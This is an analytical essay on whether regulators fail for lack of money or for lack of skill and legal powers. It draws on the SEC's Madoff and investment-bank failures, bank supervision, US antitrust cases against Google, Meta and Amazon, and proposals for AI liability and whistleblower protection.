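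In the United States these suits mostly rest on state law, which Congress can override. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking federal preemption of state laws, along with a regulator of their own. Depending on how Congress wrote it, preemption could block some of the suits that are supposed to make a large regulator unnecessary.

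Insurers could check developers before anything goes wrong. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. To release a model, a developer would need either that insurance or enough capital of its own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the firms it insures. With its members' money at stake, the insurer would enforce safety standards and review incidents.

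Employees can report problems that no disclosure duty covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers as part of a "trust but verify" approach. California's frontier model law, SB 53, requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns and give monthly updates on investigations of those concerns, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

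An internal channel helps a regulator only if the information leaves the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how a company or government could punish whistleblowers, block their messages, or divide up work so that few people know enough to report a violation. One remedy it considers is to have employees each spend the same amount of time in a building the verifier controls, so that nobody can tell who has reported something. This would be hard at a company with 100,000 employees, but frontier developers, or at least their research teams, are much smaller.

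### Four conditions

A penalty deters fully only if the regulator or the victims can collect it. If the right penalty is $2 billion and the firm has $1 billion, the most it can lose on average at a 5 per cent chance of detection is $50 million, so a violation that earns it $100 million is still profitable. Polinsky and Shavell suggest a partial remedy for such judgment-proof firms, penalising the dangerous act before it causes harm. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $10 million spill, an owner who is sure to be caught can be fined $1 million for using the tank, which it may be able to pay, instead of facing a $10 million bill after a spill. The regulator then needs staff to find and inspect the tanks.

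Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to the firm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a person's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with some harms at all, including election interference and the indirect effects of one developer's release on how recklessly its rivals behave. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a disclosure duty without connecting the violation to any particular injury.

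The evidence must also be trustworthy. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, note that the public learned of the July 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic found its own months-old cases when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. No disclosure duty could have made Anthropic report them earlier, because it didn't know about them. Liability can encourage a firm to search its records, but it can also discourage it from looking. Polinsky and Shavell cite work showing that companies may avoid monitoring their employees if they become liable for whatever they discover.

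Models that a developer uses only internally are especially hard to check. Once a company releases a model, users, researchers and competitors can report problems with it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a regulator has no comparable way to learn which unreleased models exist or what they can do. A random sample of declared models won't include an undeclared one, so the regulator would need a whistleblower or the power to search the company's systems to find it.

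Finally, the harm must be small enough to compensate afterwards. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, and money would not undo it. Weil would address this by making developers pay heavily for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that deploying the system had carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

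That award is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that US courts are reluctant to allow such multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness, so legislatures or state courts would have to change the law. The method also fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first, or if developers are confident that one would come that way. For harm on this scale, van der Merwe and colleagues prefer rules that developers have to follow in advance. Someone has to write those rules and check compliance before release, which again requires a capable regulator.

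### How the evidence could decide between the two views

If legal powers can replace most of a matching budget, investigations into regulatory failures should usually find that the regulator lacked a power or overlooked evidence it already had. In the Madoff case, for example, the SEC would have had enough information to stop the fraud with its existing staff. Antitrust agencies should do well against richer opponents when they can use the companies' own documents. Private plaintiffs or state governments should also bring some of the cases that federal agencies can't afford.

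Higher penalties should also deter violations when the number of inspections stays the same. Extra inspections should deter more where penalties are large. With a $2 billion penalty, each additional percentage point in the probability of detection adds $20 million to a firm's expected loss, compared with $5 million when the penalty is $500 million. Once the expected penalty is well above the gain from a violation, further inspections should add little deterrence.

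Evaluation costs for frontier AI should stay flat, as noted above, and a small team with full access should find problems that a larger team without it misses. Insurers should be willing to cover developers and should demand precautions in return. If they refuse to cover the worst risks, or sell cover without examining how a developer manages those risks, liability will replace much less of the regulator's work than Weil expects.

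## Whether lack of money explains the SEC's failures over Madoff and the investment banks

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme for at least 16 years. He paid departing clients with other clients' deposits and sent all his clients statements showing trades he had never made. He confessed in December 2008, after markets fell, and prosecutors put the losses at $13 billion to $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. By then the SEC had examined or investigated his business five times.

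The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, spent eight months working out how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarises the resulting 450-page report for the Senate Banking Committee.

### Five inquiries

In 1992 the SEC learned that an unregistered company was offering "100%" safe investments with remarkably steady returns. The staff suspected a Ponzi scheme and found that the company had placed all its clients' money with Madoff. They made sure the clients got their money back, but apparently never considered that Madoff might have taken it from other clients. The staff also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares centrally for brokers, but got them from Madoff instead.

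Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, sent the SEC versions of the same complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC's Boston office took him seriously and passed the case to New York, where Madoff worked. A branch chief there took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined to pick up his thick file on Madoff, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

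A hedge fund manager's complaint in 2003 and another firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners came across in 2004, led to two more examinations, one by a Washington team and the other by a New York team. Both focused on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), although the emails had made the examiners who found them wonder whether Madoff was trading at all. Neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one that the other already had the information it wanted.

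The Washington team drafted a letter asking NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for independent data on Madoff's trades. It never sent the letter because the examiners thought the data would take too long to review. The New York team wrote to Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his trades in London. Barclays replied that his account there had no recent activity, but the examiners later testified that their assistant director never showed them the reply.

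The last investigation followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, but the lawyers spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They accepted his explanation that his returns came from a "gut feel" for the market. NASD told them that he had held no options on a particular date, although options were part of his supposed strategy, and they did nothing about it. They also asked him for his DTC account number but never called DTC. Madoff had expected them to call the following Monday, and The Daily Beast's *Catch Me If You Can* reports that he told Kotz's staff, "I thought it was the end game, over".

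### What the missing check would have cost

SEC Inspector General David Kotz hired consultants, who redid the check that the examiners had skipped. His office's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that, according to Madoff's paperwork for one client fund, the fund owned 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. The Depository Trust Company's records for that day showed his firm holding 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many.

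The consultants also sampled stocks that Madoff claimed to have traded for another client in March 2005. For every stock on every day they checked, the claimed volume was between two and 12 times what his firm had reported to the market. Madoff had invented so much trading that an examiner would have needed only a handful of records to detect the fraud, far fewer than the 300 in the earlier sampling example.

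The audit doesn't include the cost of the check, but a rough estimate is possible from the SEC's accounts. In fiscal year 2005 the SEC spent $890 million and had 3,851 full-time staff, or about $231,000 each including overheads, which is about $1,000 per working day. Two examiners spending a week comparing DTC's records with a client's statements would have cost about $10,000. Five people working for three months, which would have left time to write to London and follow up the replies, would have cost about $300,000, or one three-thousandth of the year's budget.

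Comparing Madoff's claimed trades with the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC) would have cost the SEC much the same if he had claimed ten times as many. His wealth made no difference either, because the records were DTC's. Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, told senators that DTC had given his own staff the data without any trouble, and that the SEC could have obtained it without a subpoena. Madoff's client funds had no such access, and the SEC was one of only a few bodies that could make the comparison.

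Kotz agreed at the hearing that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. His consultants wrote more cautiously that the discrepancy would have been a "significant red flag" that would probably have led to discovery after further inquiry. Madoff could have said he traded in Europe, as he told some examiners, and the SEC would then have needed help from foreign regulators. Checking the Treasury bills he claimed to own would also have been difficult, because banks outside the SEC's authority could have held them.

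A cheap check also becomes expensive if an agency has to do it often. Robert Khuzami, who had just become head of enforcement, told the committee that the SEC received more than 700,000 tips and complaints a year. Spending $10,000 on each would have cost $7 billion, more than seven times its budget. The SEC has to choose which ones to pursue, and a short-staffed agency will probably choose badly more often. But the SEC had already chosen to investigate Madoff, and it opened five inquiries without taking the step that would have settled them.

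### Shortages of time and shortages of skill

In the Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify the Bernard* (2010), one senator blamed a lack of money and another blamed poor use of resources. Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, said the SEC was "outgunned", with about 3,650 staff overseeing 35,000 entities. He wanted the SEC to keep the fees it collects so that it could pay experienced people enough to stop them leaving for hedge funds after three years. Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, had said earlier that the agency did not know how to use the resources it already had.

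Kotz told Schumer that the junior examiners on one major examination had no branch chief to supervise them because none was available. Supervisors also interrupted the Washington examination for a review of mutual funds, and the team never resumed it. Examiners kept their inquiries narrow partly because they thought they lacked the staff to look at larger questions. Managers cared about how many examinations they finished in a year, so when the scheduled time at Madoff's office ran out, they told examiners who wanted to stay to move on.

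But Kotz told Shelby that "it is more than just resources", and most of the missed opportunities support his view. A heavy workload was at least part of the reason the NASD letter went unsent and the examination was interrupted. But ignoring the replies from Barclays and NASD saved hardly any time, since the SEC already had them. The staff could have asked DTC for records in 1992 as easily as they asked Madoff, and calling DTC in 2006 would have taken minutes.

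The SEC also had people on staff with the skills the teams lacked, so it did not need more money to hire them. None of the enforcement lawyers on the case had investigated a Ponzi scheme, and nobody asked the colleagues who had. Nobody asked the Office of International Affairs about Madoff's supposed European trades either. The examination teams, which specialised in brokers, did not consult the examiners who routinely verified investment advisers' returns and assets.

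The SEC's failures over Madoff did not all coincide with staff cuts. Its staff grew by 8.5 per cent in fiscal year 2005, when the New York team was at work, then fell by 10 per cent over the next two years, during the last investigation. The 1992 failure came long before either change. Rapid hiring may even have added to the inexperience, because new examiners need time and supervision to become useful.

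Whether the SEC also lacked the will is harder to establish. Senator Charles Grassley blamed "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite", according to The Washington Times (2009). Madoff used his standing with examiners, telling them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. When he became angry about requests for documents, their superiors gave them little support. However, Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered, and the staff denied fearing for their careers. He said many of the junior staff had worked very hard, but in the wrong direction. More than 20 people had made mistakes, and at the time of the hearing the SEC had not dismissed any of them over the report.

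The examiners' inexperience also did harm that having no examiners would not have done. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business and found no fraud, and some then gave him their money. One hedge fund professional told Kotz that he had seen Markopolos's complaint but felt sure the SEC would have caught any Ponzi scheme. The SEC may therefore do more harm by examining a firm incompetently than by not examining it at all.

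The remedies were mostly inexpensive. Kotz's consultants made 37 recommendations, including a named leader for every examination, a written plan, and a requirement to verify a sample of trades with an outside party whenever someone alleges fraud. The examinations office accepted all of them. By September 2009 the SEC had brought 45 Ponzi scheme cases that year, substantially more than in the same period of 2008, although its staff had grown by only about 4 per cent. Some of the increase probably came from the financial crisis, which exposed many such schemes when investors asked for their money back.

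### The investment banks

The SEC's other major failure of 2008, its supervision of investment banks, had less to do with detection. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, under which it directly supervised the parent companies of five banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Until then it had regulated only their brokerage businesses.

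The programme was voluntary. A bank agreed to supervision of the whole group, and in return its brokerage could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed, instead of following the SEC's standard rule. Joining also let the banks avoid restrictions that the European Union would have placed on the operations of any American group with no overall supervisor. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes these terms and the programme's small staff. About 13 "monitors", in teams of three, met the banks' employees and read their financial reports, and seven more people carried out inspections.

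The five banks' annual reports for 2007 show combined assets of about $4.3 trillion, or more than $200 billion for each of the 20 staff. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections to the division that ran the programme. Eighteen months later the division had not completed any. The inspections office had no permanent head. The SEC had approved four of the five banks for the programme before it finished inspecting them. On these facts, it is hard to argue that the programme had reached its threshold capacity.

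The SEC's monitors nonetheless saw much of what was wrong at Bear Stearns, which collapsed in March 2008. They knew that it held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily relative to its capital, and that its risk managers were understaffed and sometimes knew little about mortgage securities. They did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The bank was also complying with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it failed, so the rules may have been inadequate, which more inspectors would not have corrected.

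A separate SEC division reviewed Bear Stearns's annual report for 2006 and took seven and a half months to send the bank questions about its exposure to subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers that set off the crisis. The bank's answer was due in October 2007, but the SEC kept granting extensions and received it at the end of January 2008. The second reviewer finished reading it in April, after the bank had collapsed. Staffing may explain the delay in sending the questions, but it doesn't explain why the SEC failed to enforce its own deadline.

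The inspector general's audit did not set out to establish why Bear Stearns failed, and its findings do not prove that better supervision would have saved it. Cox pointed to the SEC's lack of legal power. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", because the banks could leave the programme whenever they liked. The division running it told the auditors that this freedom caused tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose tougher requirements. But the SEC had some bargaining power, since a bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and might have had trouble in Europe. The audit found little sign that the division had used this power.

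### Supervisors who were already inside

Bank regulators have failed even with more access than the SEC had. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $307 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008. Its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had examiners at the bank and the power to issue binding orders. A Senate investigation found that the examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies from 2004 to 2008, yet the agency took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending in those years.

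The agency was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and the largest payer, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue. A larger budget from the same source might have made it even more reluctant to confront the bank. When an industry pays for its own oversight, as some of the AI proposals described above would require, how the money reaches the regulator may matter as much as the amount.

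The Federal Reserve had a dedicated team supervising Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after a run by depositors. The Fed's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and they were too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The review also gives the resource argument some support, because the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

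Access therefore solved only part of the problem. At both banks, as at Bear Stearns, supervisors had recorded serious weaknesses well before the collapse, but they had no firm deadline by which the bank had to correct each one or face a penalty. Such a rule costs little to write. Enforcing it against a large bank could be expensive if the bank went to court, and would require senior officials willing to risk being wrong.

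### Where the SEC's money went

Congress gave the SEC much more money after 2008. Burton (2019), in *Reforming the Securities and Exchange Commission*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, calculated that the agency's budget grew by 82 percent in the ten years to fiscal year 2018, while prices rose by about 15 percent. Total staff grew by a third, but enforcement staff grew by only 19.6 percent, from 1,148 to 1,373, while management and administrative support staff grew by 60 percent. One SEC employee in five was a manager, compared with about one in eight across the federal government. Burton agreed with the SEC's critics that it did too little about fraud at large financial institutions, but he thought better management would fix this without more money.

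People who want a larger budget compare the SEC's resources with its workload, while Burton compares them with what the agency had in the past. He quotes Kurt Schacht, who argued in 2018 that limited resources affected the SEC's ability to police increasingly complex markets, and the law professor John Coffee, who called the agency "severely resource constrained" in 2017. Both sides could be right, particularly because Congress gave the SEC new duties after the financial crisis.

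Burton's figures have other weaknesses. He starts in 2008, shortly after staff numbers had declined. Staff grew by 22 per cent in the 13 years after the 2005 peak. He also criticises spending on contracts for "support", which came to $138 million in fiscal year 2017, but this included $45 million for lawyers and $25 million for expert witnesses, both of which an agency needs if it takes companies to court. Nearly half of all contract spending went on information technology, the kind of investment that Schumer thought the SEC needed to keep up with the markets. Burton's evidence on managers is stronger. Because the growth he describes came after the failures, it shows how the SEC later used its money but not whether it was short of money when Madoff was operating.

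The table uses Burton's figures up to 2018 and Paul Atkins's request to Congress for 2026. None of the sums allow for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | Budget | Budget per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,851 | $0.89 billion | $231,000 |
| 2007 | 3,465 | $0.88 billion | $254,000 |
| 2009 | 3,656 | $0.96 billion | $263,000 |
| 2018 | 4,682 | $1.65 billion | $352,000 |
| 2026 (request) | about 4,100 | $2.149 billion | $524,000 |

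The SEC's 2026 budget request was 30 per cent above its 2018 budget, roughly in line with the rise in consumer prices, but would pay for 12 per cent fewer staff. It would still have about 12 per cent more staff than in 2009. Its ability to catch another fraud like Madoff's depends less on how many people it lost in 2025 than on whether they were the ones who knew how to verify a trade.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

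If some SEC offices lost far more staff than others in 2025, investigators can test whether money or skill better explains the agency's failures. Since the Madoff case, the SEC has required examiners to routinely verify assets with outside parties. If money is the main constraint, the offices that lost the most staff should now skip this step more often, take longer to act on credible complaints and close more examinations with questions unanswered. If skill matters more, results should depend on how many experienced examiners and supervisors an office kept, and offices of similar size should differ widely.

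The SEC's case files could be even more informative. An auditor could take a random sample of closed examinations, find where the staff dropped a line of inquiry, and look for the reason. An email showing that nobody was free to read the data would suggest a shortage of money. A reply that nobody read or understood would suggest a lack of skill, and a supervisor's decision not to upset an important firm would suggest a lack of will. Kotz looked for such reasons in the Madoff case, but only after the fraud had come to light, and a single notorious failure may not be typical. Statistical studies of SEC budgets cover many more cases but seldom reveal why an examiner stopped.

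A fraud that an understaffed office misses in 2026 may not surface for years, so investigators should not wait for another scandal. The inspector general could instead test the agency by sending it realistic complaints about fictitious firms, some as detailed as Markopolos's, and recording how many lead someone to contact an outside party. Repeating the test after a change in staffing, and again after a change in training, would show which had the larger effect.

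## Whether antitrust authorities can win against firms that outspend them

Since 2020 the US government has sued Google (twice), Meta, Amazon and Apple for monopolisation. It won both cases against Google and lost the one against Meta, and the other two are undecided. The contest model gives an agency outspent ten to one a one-in-eleven chance of winning a case. At those odds, the government would have had about a 2 per cent chance of winning at least two of the three decided cases. The agencies have done much worse at getting the remedies they wanted. In September 2026, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put their record in trying to break up large technology companies at 0–3.

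To win a monopolisation case, an agency has to prove that the company has monopoly power in a particular market and gained or kept it by means other than competing well. The table shows where four of the cases stood in early December 2026. The Justice Department's case against Apple, filed in 2024, has not reached trial either.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy or trial | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
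| Google search (Justice Department and states) | October 2020 | August 2024, Google lost | September 2025: no sale of the Chrome browser, but a ban on exclusive contracts | Both sides are appealing |
| Google advertising technology (Justice Department and states) | January 2023 | April 2025, Google lost on two of three markets | September 2026: no sale, but six years of rules on conduct | Google is appealing |
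| Meta (FTC) | December 2020 | November 2025, Meta won | None | The FTC is appealing |
| Amazon (FTC and states) | September 2023 | None yet | Trial expected in 2027 | Awaiting trial |

### Google's two defeats

The search case concerned Google's payments to Apple, phone makers and others for making its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta found that most people never change the default, so the contracts kept rivals such as Microsoft's Bing out of a large part of the market. About 90 per cent of US searches already went through Google. Mehta relied heavily on the company's own records, including a 2020 study in which Google found it could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue.

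Google's wealth hurt its case, because the size of its payments was evidence of how much the defaults mattered. No expert Google hired could change what its employees had written years earlier. The Justice Department also had a good precedent in the appeals court's 2001 ruling against Microsoft, which had used similar contracts to protect Windows.

The department then asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. He refused, partly because AI chatbots had become possible rivals to Google since the trial. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The two sides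 jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

The other case concerned the software website publishers use to sell advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally tied its ad server, which publishers use to manage their space, to its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for it. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, for tools advertisers use.

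Google's money did buy it one procedural success, a trial without a jury. The government was entitled to a jury because it had claimed damages for federal agencies that bought advertising. Google sent a cheque for about $2.3 million to cover the whole claim, and Brinkema then heard the case herself and ruled against Google.

Google had less success in trying to move the case to New York, where publishers and advertisers were already suing it. Brinkema kept it in Virginia, whose federal court is known for its speed, and ruled 27 months after the government sued. The search case took 45 months to reach the same stage, and the Meta case took 59. A strict timetable limits how much a rich defendant can delay a case, without costing the agency anything.

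On 2 September 2026 Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising business (ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026)). Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, criticises her reasons. Brinkema thought that a sale would be too complex and that rules on sharing data and working with rival exchanges would achieve the same result. She also objected that the government had no buyer lined up, though potential buyers had testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business. Like Mehta, she thought AI might disrupt the market by itself.

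Neither side's legal budget explains Brinkema's reasoning, but the remedy she chose may make budgets matter more. The government could have overseen a sale once, but now someone has to check for six years that Google's auctions treat rivals fairly, while Google can rewrite the software whenever it likes. The plaintiffs had asked for 15 years. Brinkema's plan includes a monitor and a technical committee, and courts can make the defendant pay for such bodies, as Microsoft did after its 2002 settlement. The government's lawyers would still have to go back to court over any serious violation. In the search case, Google is already arguing that the Justice Department's demands go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

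### Why the FTC lost to Meta

The FTC accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, though the agency had let both purchases go ahead. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint in 2021 because it didn't support the claim that the company had a monopoly. He let a stronger version proceed in 2022 and held a trial of more than six weeks in 2025.

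The case depended on which apps compete with Meta's. The FTC said that Facebook and Instagram belonged to a market for "personal social networking", where their only rivals were Snapchat and a tiny app called MeWe. Meta said that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. Economists test a proposed market by imagining that one company owns every product in it. If a small price increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the market, the market is too narrow. Facebook and Instagram are free, so a price increase here means a worse app, such as one with more advertisements.

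Nobody had directly measured how readily users would substitute other apps for Meta's, but Meta had evidence that came close. Its expert John List tracked the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds. List compared each app's share of the freed time with its usual share of people's time. Among those who gave up Facebook time, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its usual share and YouTube's was 2.1 times, compared with 1.9 for Snapchat, which the FTC considered a real competitor.

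Events outside Meta's control supported the same conclusion. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while use had not changed in a comparison group that List constructed from other countries. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, use of Instagram rose by at least 58 per cent.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Boasberg called the payment experiment "the single best evidence" of what people treat as alternatives to Meta's apps, and wrote that the FTC had offered "no empirical evidence of substitution whatsoever". Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube. The FTC's own expert estimated that Meta's share was 54 per cent without YouTube. Boasberg cited a review of past cases showing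 that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75 per cent.

A bigger budget would probably not have changed this. List's experiment did not need access to Meta's systems. If all 6,000 people had cut an hour a day for four weeks, the payments would have totaled $672,000, plus the cost of economists' time. The FTC spends roughly $190 million a year on competition work and could have afforded its own version, but it would have risked getting the same result.

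The FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill, warned that such experiments can mislead. A monopolist has already raised its price to the point where some customers are ready to leave, so a further increase drives them to poor substitutes and makes the monopolist appear to face real competition. Boasberg replied that advertisements, the main "price" in the FTC's theory, barely affected use, since people who saw none on Facebook spent only 7 per cent more time there. He also doubted that Hemphill was neutral, because Hemphill had urged the FTC to investigate Meta before the agency hired him. The FTC could have chosen another expert without necessarily spending more.

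A better argument that Meta's resources mattered is that a company can run many studies on its own users and bring the most helpful ones to court, while the agency has to find the others through document requests. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours strong enforcement, argues that Boasberg gave decisive weight to Meta's experiments. *FTC v. Meta*, by Carlton, List and colleagues, defends the quantitative approach, but Meta had hired them for the case. Still, Meta did not arrange India's TikTok ban, and YouTube's records of the 2025 shutdown showed users moving from TikTok to Meta's apps.

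Delay probably hurt the FTC more than any difference in spending on experts. The agency can seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg required proof that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. He accepted that the market the FTC described might have existed when the agency sued in 2020, or when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp. TikTok grew from about 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020 to more than 170 million by early 2025. Meta had copied its short-video format, and by 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts.

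More staff might have brought the case to trial somewhat sooner, but the FTC's weak first complaint delayed it by about six months, and a defendant whose market is moving in its favour has no reason to hurry. Stopping the purchases before they happened would have taken the FTC the fewest resources. But it would still have had to show in 2012 that a company with very few employees and no revenue could become a serious rival to Facebook, which was far from obvious.

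The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026, and 28 states and the District of Columbia have backed it (Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado*). The court had not scheduled a hearing by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta.

### Amazon's two cases

The FTC and 17 states accuse Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pressing them to use its delivery service. In 2024 Judge John Chun let most of the case go ahead. Axios' *Big Tech vanquishes Washington* reported that the trial was unlikely before 2027, more than three years after the FTC sued. Online shopping could change substantially in that time, as social media did during the Meta case.

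The FTC did better in another case against Amazon. The company was just as rich, but a simpler law gave the agency much less to prove. In June 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of signing people up for its Prime subscription without proper consent, relying partly on a 2010 statute that requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before taking payment details. The FTC did not have to define a market or measure competition. Shortly before the trial, Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure requirement. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion days after the trial began, 27 months after the FTC sued, and admitted no wrongdoing.

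### What a case costs

Most of what agencies spend outside their own payroll on a big case goes to economists. In January 2025 Khan and the attorneys general of 11 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands told Senator Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, that outside experts in a single monopolisation case can cost well over $25 million (FTC, 2025). Their letter also quoted Kanter's figure of up to $30 million, which is 12 per cent of the Antitrust Division's budget for 2026.

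The letter describes an arms race in which defendants hire several experts and the agency must answer each one. A few consulting firms supply most of the support staff for testifying economists, and those firms work mainly for defendants. The agencies therefore pay companies whose other clients they may be suing. The agencies have hired more economists, but they told Lee that hiring had not kept up with the work.

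Expensive experts do not always help the side that pays them. When the Justice Department challenged an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue, the judge gave no weight to three defence experts because of their apparent bias. In the FTC's case against a merger of two handbag makers, another judge rejected a defence expert's calculations as unreliable. The agencies won both cases, but they had to spend millions of dollars on rebuttal, which left less money for other cases.

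Khan and the attorneys general suggested that losing defendants should pay for the winning side's experts and lawyers. That would make a strong case almost free for the agency and discourage defendants from adding experts they don't need. It would do little for a doubtful case, because an agency that lost, as the FTC did against Meta, would recover nothing and still pay its own costs. The agency would also need enough money to fund the case for several years before any repayment.

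Merger filing fees, which fund part of the agencies' work, range from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $2 million each. The Antitrust Division can now keep fees above its $245 million appropriation, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Fee income rises with the number and size of mergers, so the division receives more money when a merger boom increases its workload. It receives no additional fees when a dominant company spends more on lawyers or protects its position without buying other companies.

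For fiscal year 2027 a House subcommittee proposed $313 million for the division, 28 per cent more than in 2026. The FTC asked for $426.7 million, up from $383.6 million. The division's extra $68 million would pay for experts in two more cases at Kanter's figure, if it had the lawyers to run them.

Steptoe cites an estimate that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division lost at least 86 attorneys and economists after President Trump's second term began, and puts the FTC's losses at around 60. Acting chiefs were running 10 of the division's 11 sections. A smaller staff is likely to drop monopoly investigations first because, unlike merger reviews, they have no legal deadlines. Steptoe thinks the losses may make the agencies readier to settle, though it adds that the new leadership may simply prefer settlements. It also warns companies not to assume that the departures have ended the threat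 of enforcement, partly because many of the lawyers have gone to work for the states.

### State governments and private plaintiffs

Some states have doubled or tripled their antitrust resources in three years, according to a Minnesota official quoted by Steptoe. States can share the cost of a case and continue it when the federal government stops. In 2026 the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in the middle of a trial, but 34 states carried on and won a jury verdict. Federal lawyers had helped to build the case, so the verdict doesn't show that the states could have won alone.

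Companies harmed by a monopoly can also sue, and US law gives winners three times their losses plus lawyers' fees. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over the rules and fees of its app store for Android phones. In December 2023 a jury took less than four hours to find for Epic on every count, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Google had let employees' internal chats be deleted automatically, and the judge told the jurors that they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google, a penalty for destroying records that helps plaintiffs of any size.

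Unlike most developers who depend on Google, Epic had annual revenue in the billions and an owner willing to fight for years. It still lost most of a similar case against Apple, winning only on Apple's rule against telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Private suits depend on a rich and stubborn victim or a class of smaller ones, though a government win can make them cheaper. Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a class of website publishers are using the Justice Department's advertising victory over Google in their own case in New York. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google has asked the judge to postpone the trial during its appeal.

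### Europe's duties in advance

The European Union has changed what its regulator has to prove. Under its older method, which resembled the American one, the European Commission opened a formal case in 2010 over Google's favouring of its own shopping service in search results, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won in the EU's highest court in 2024.

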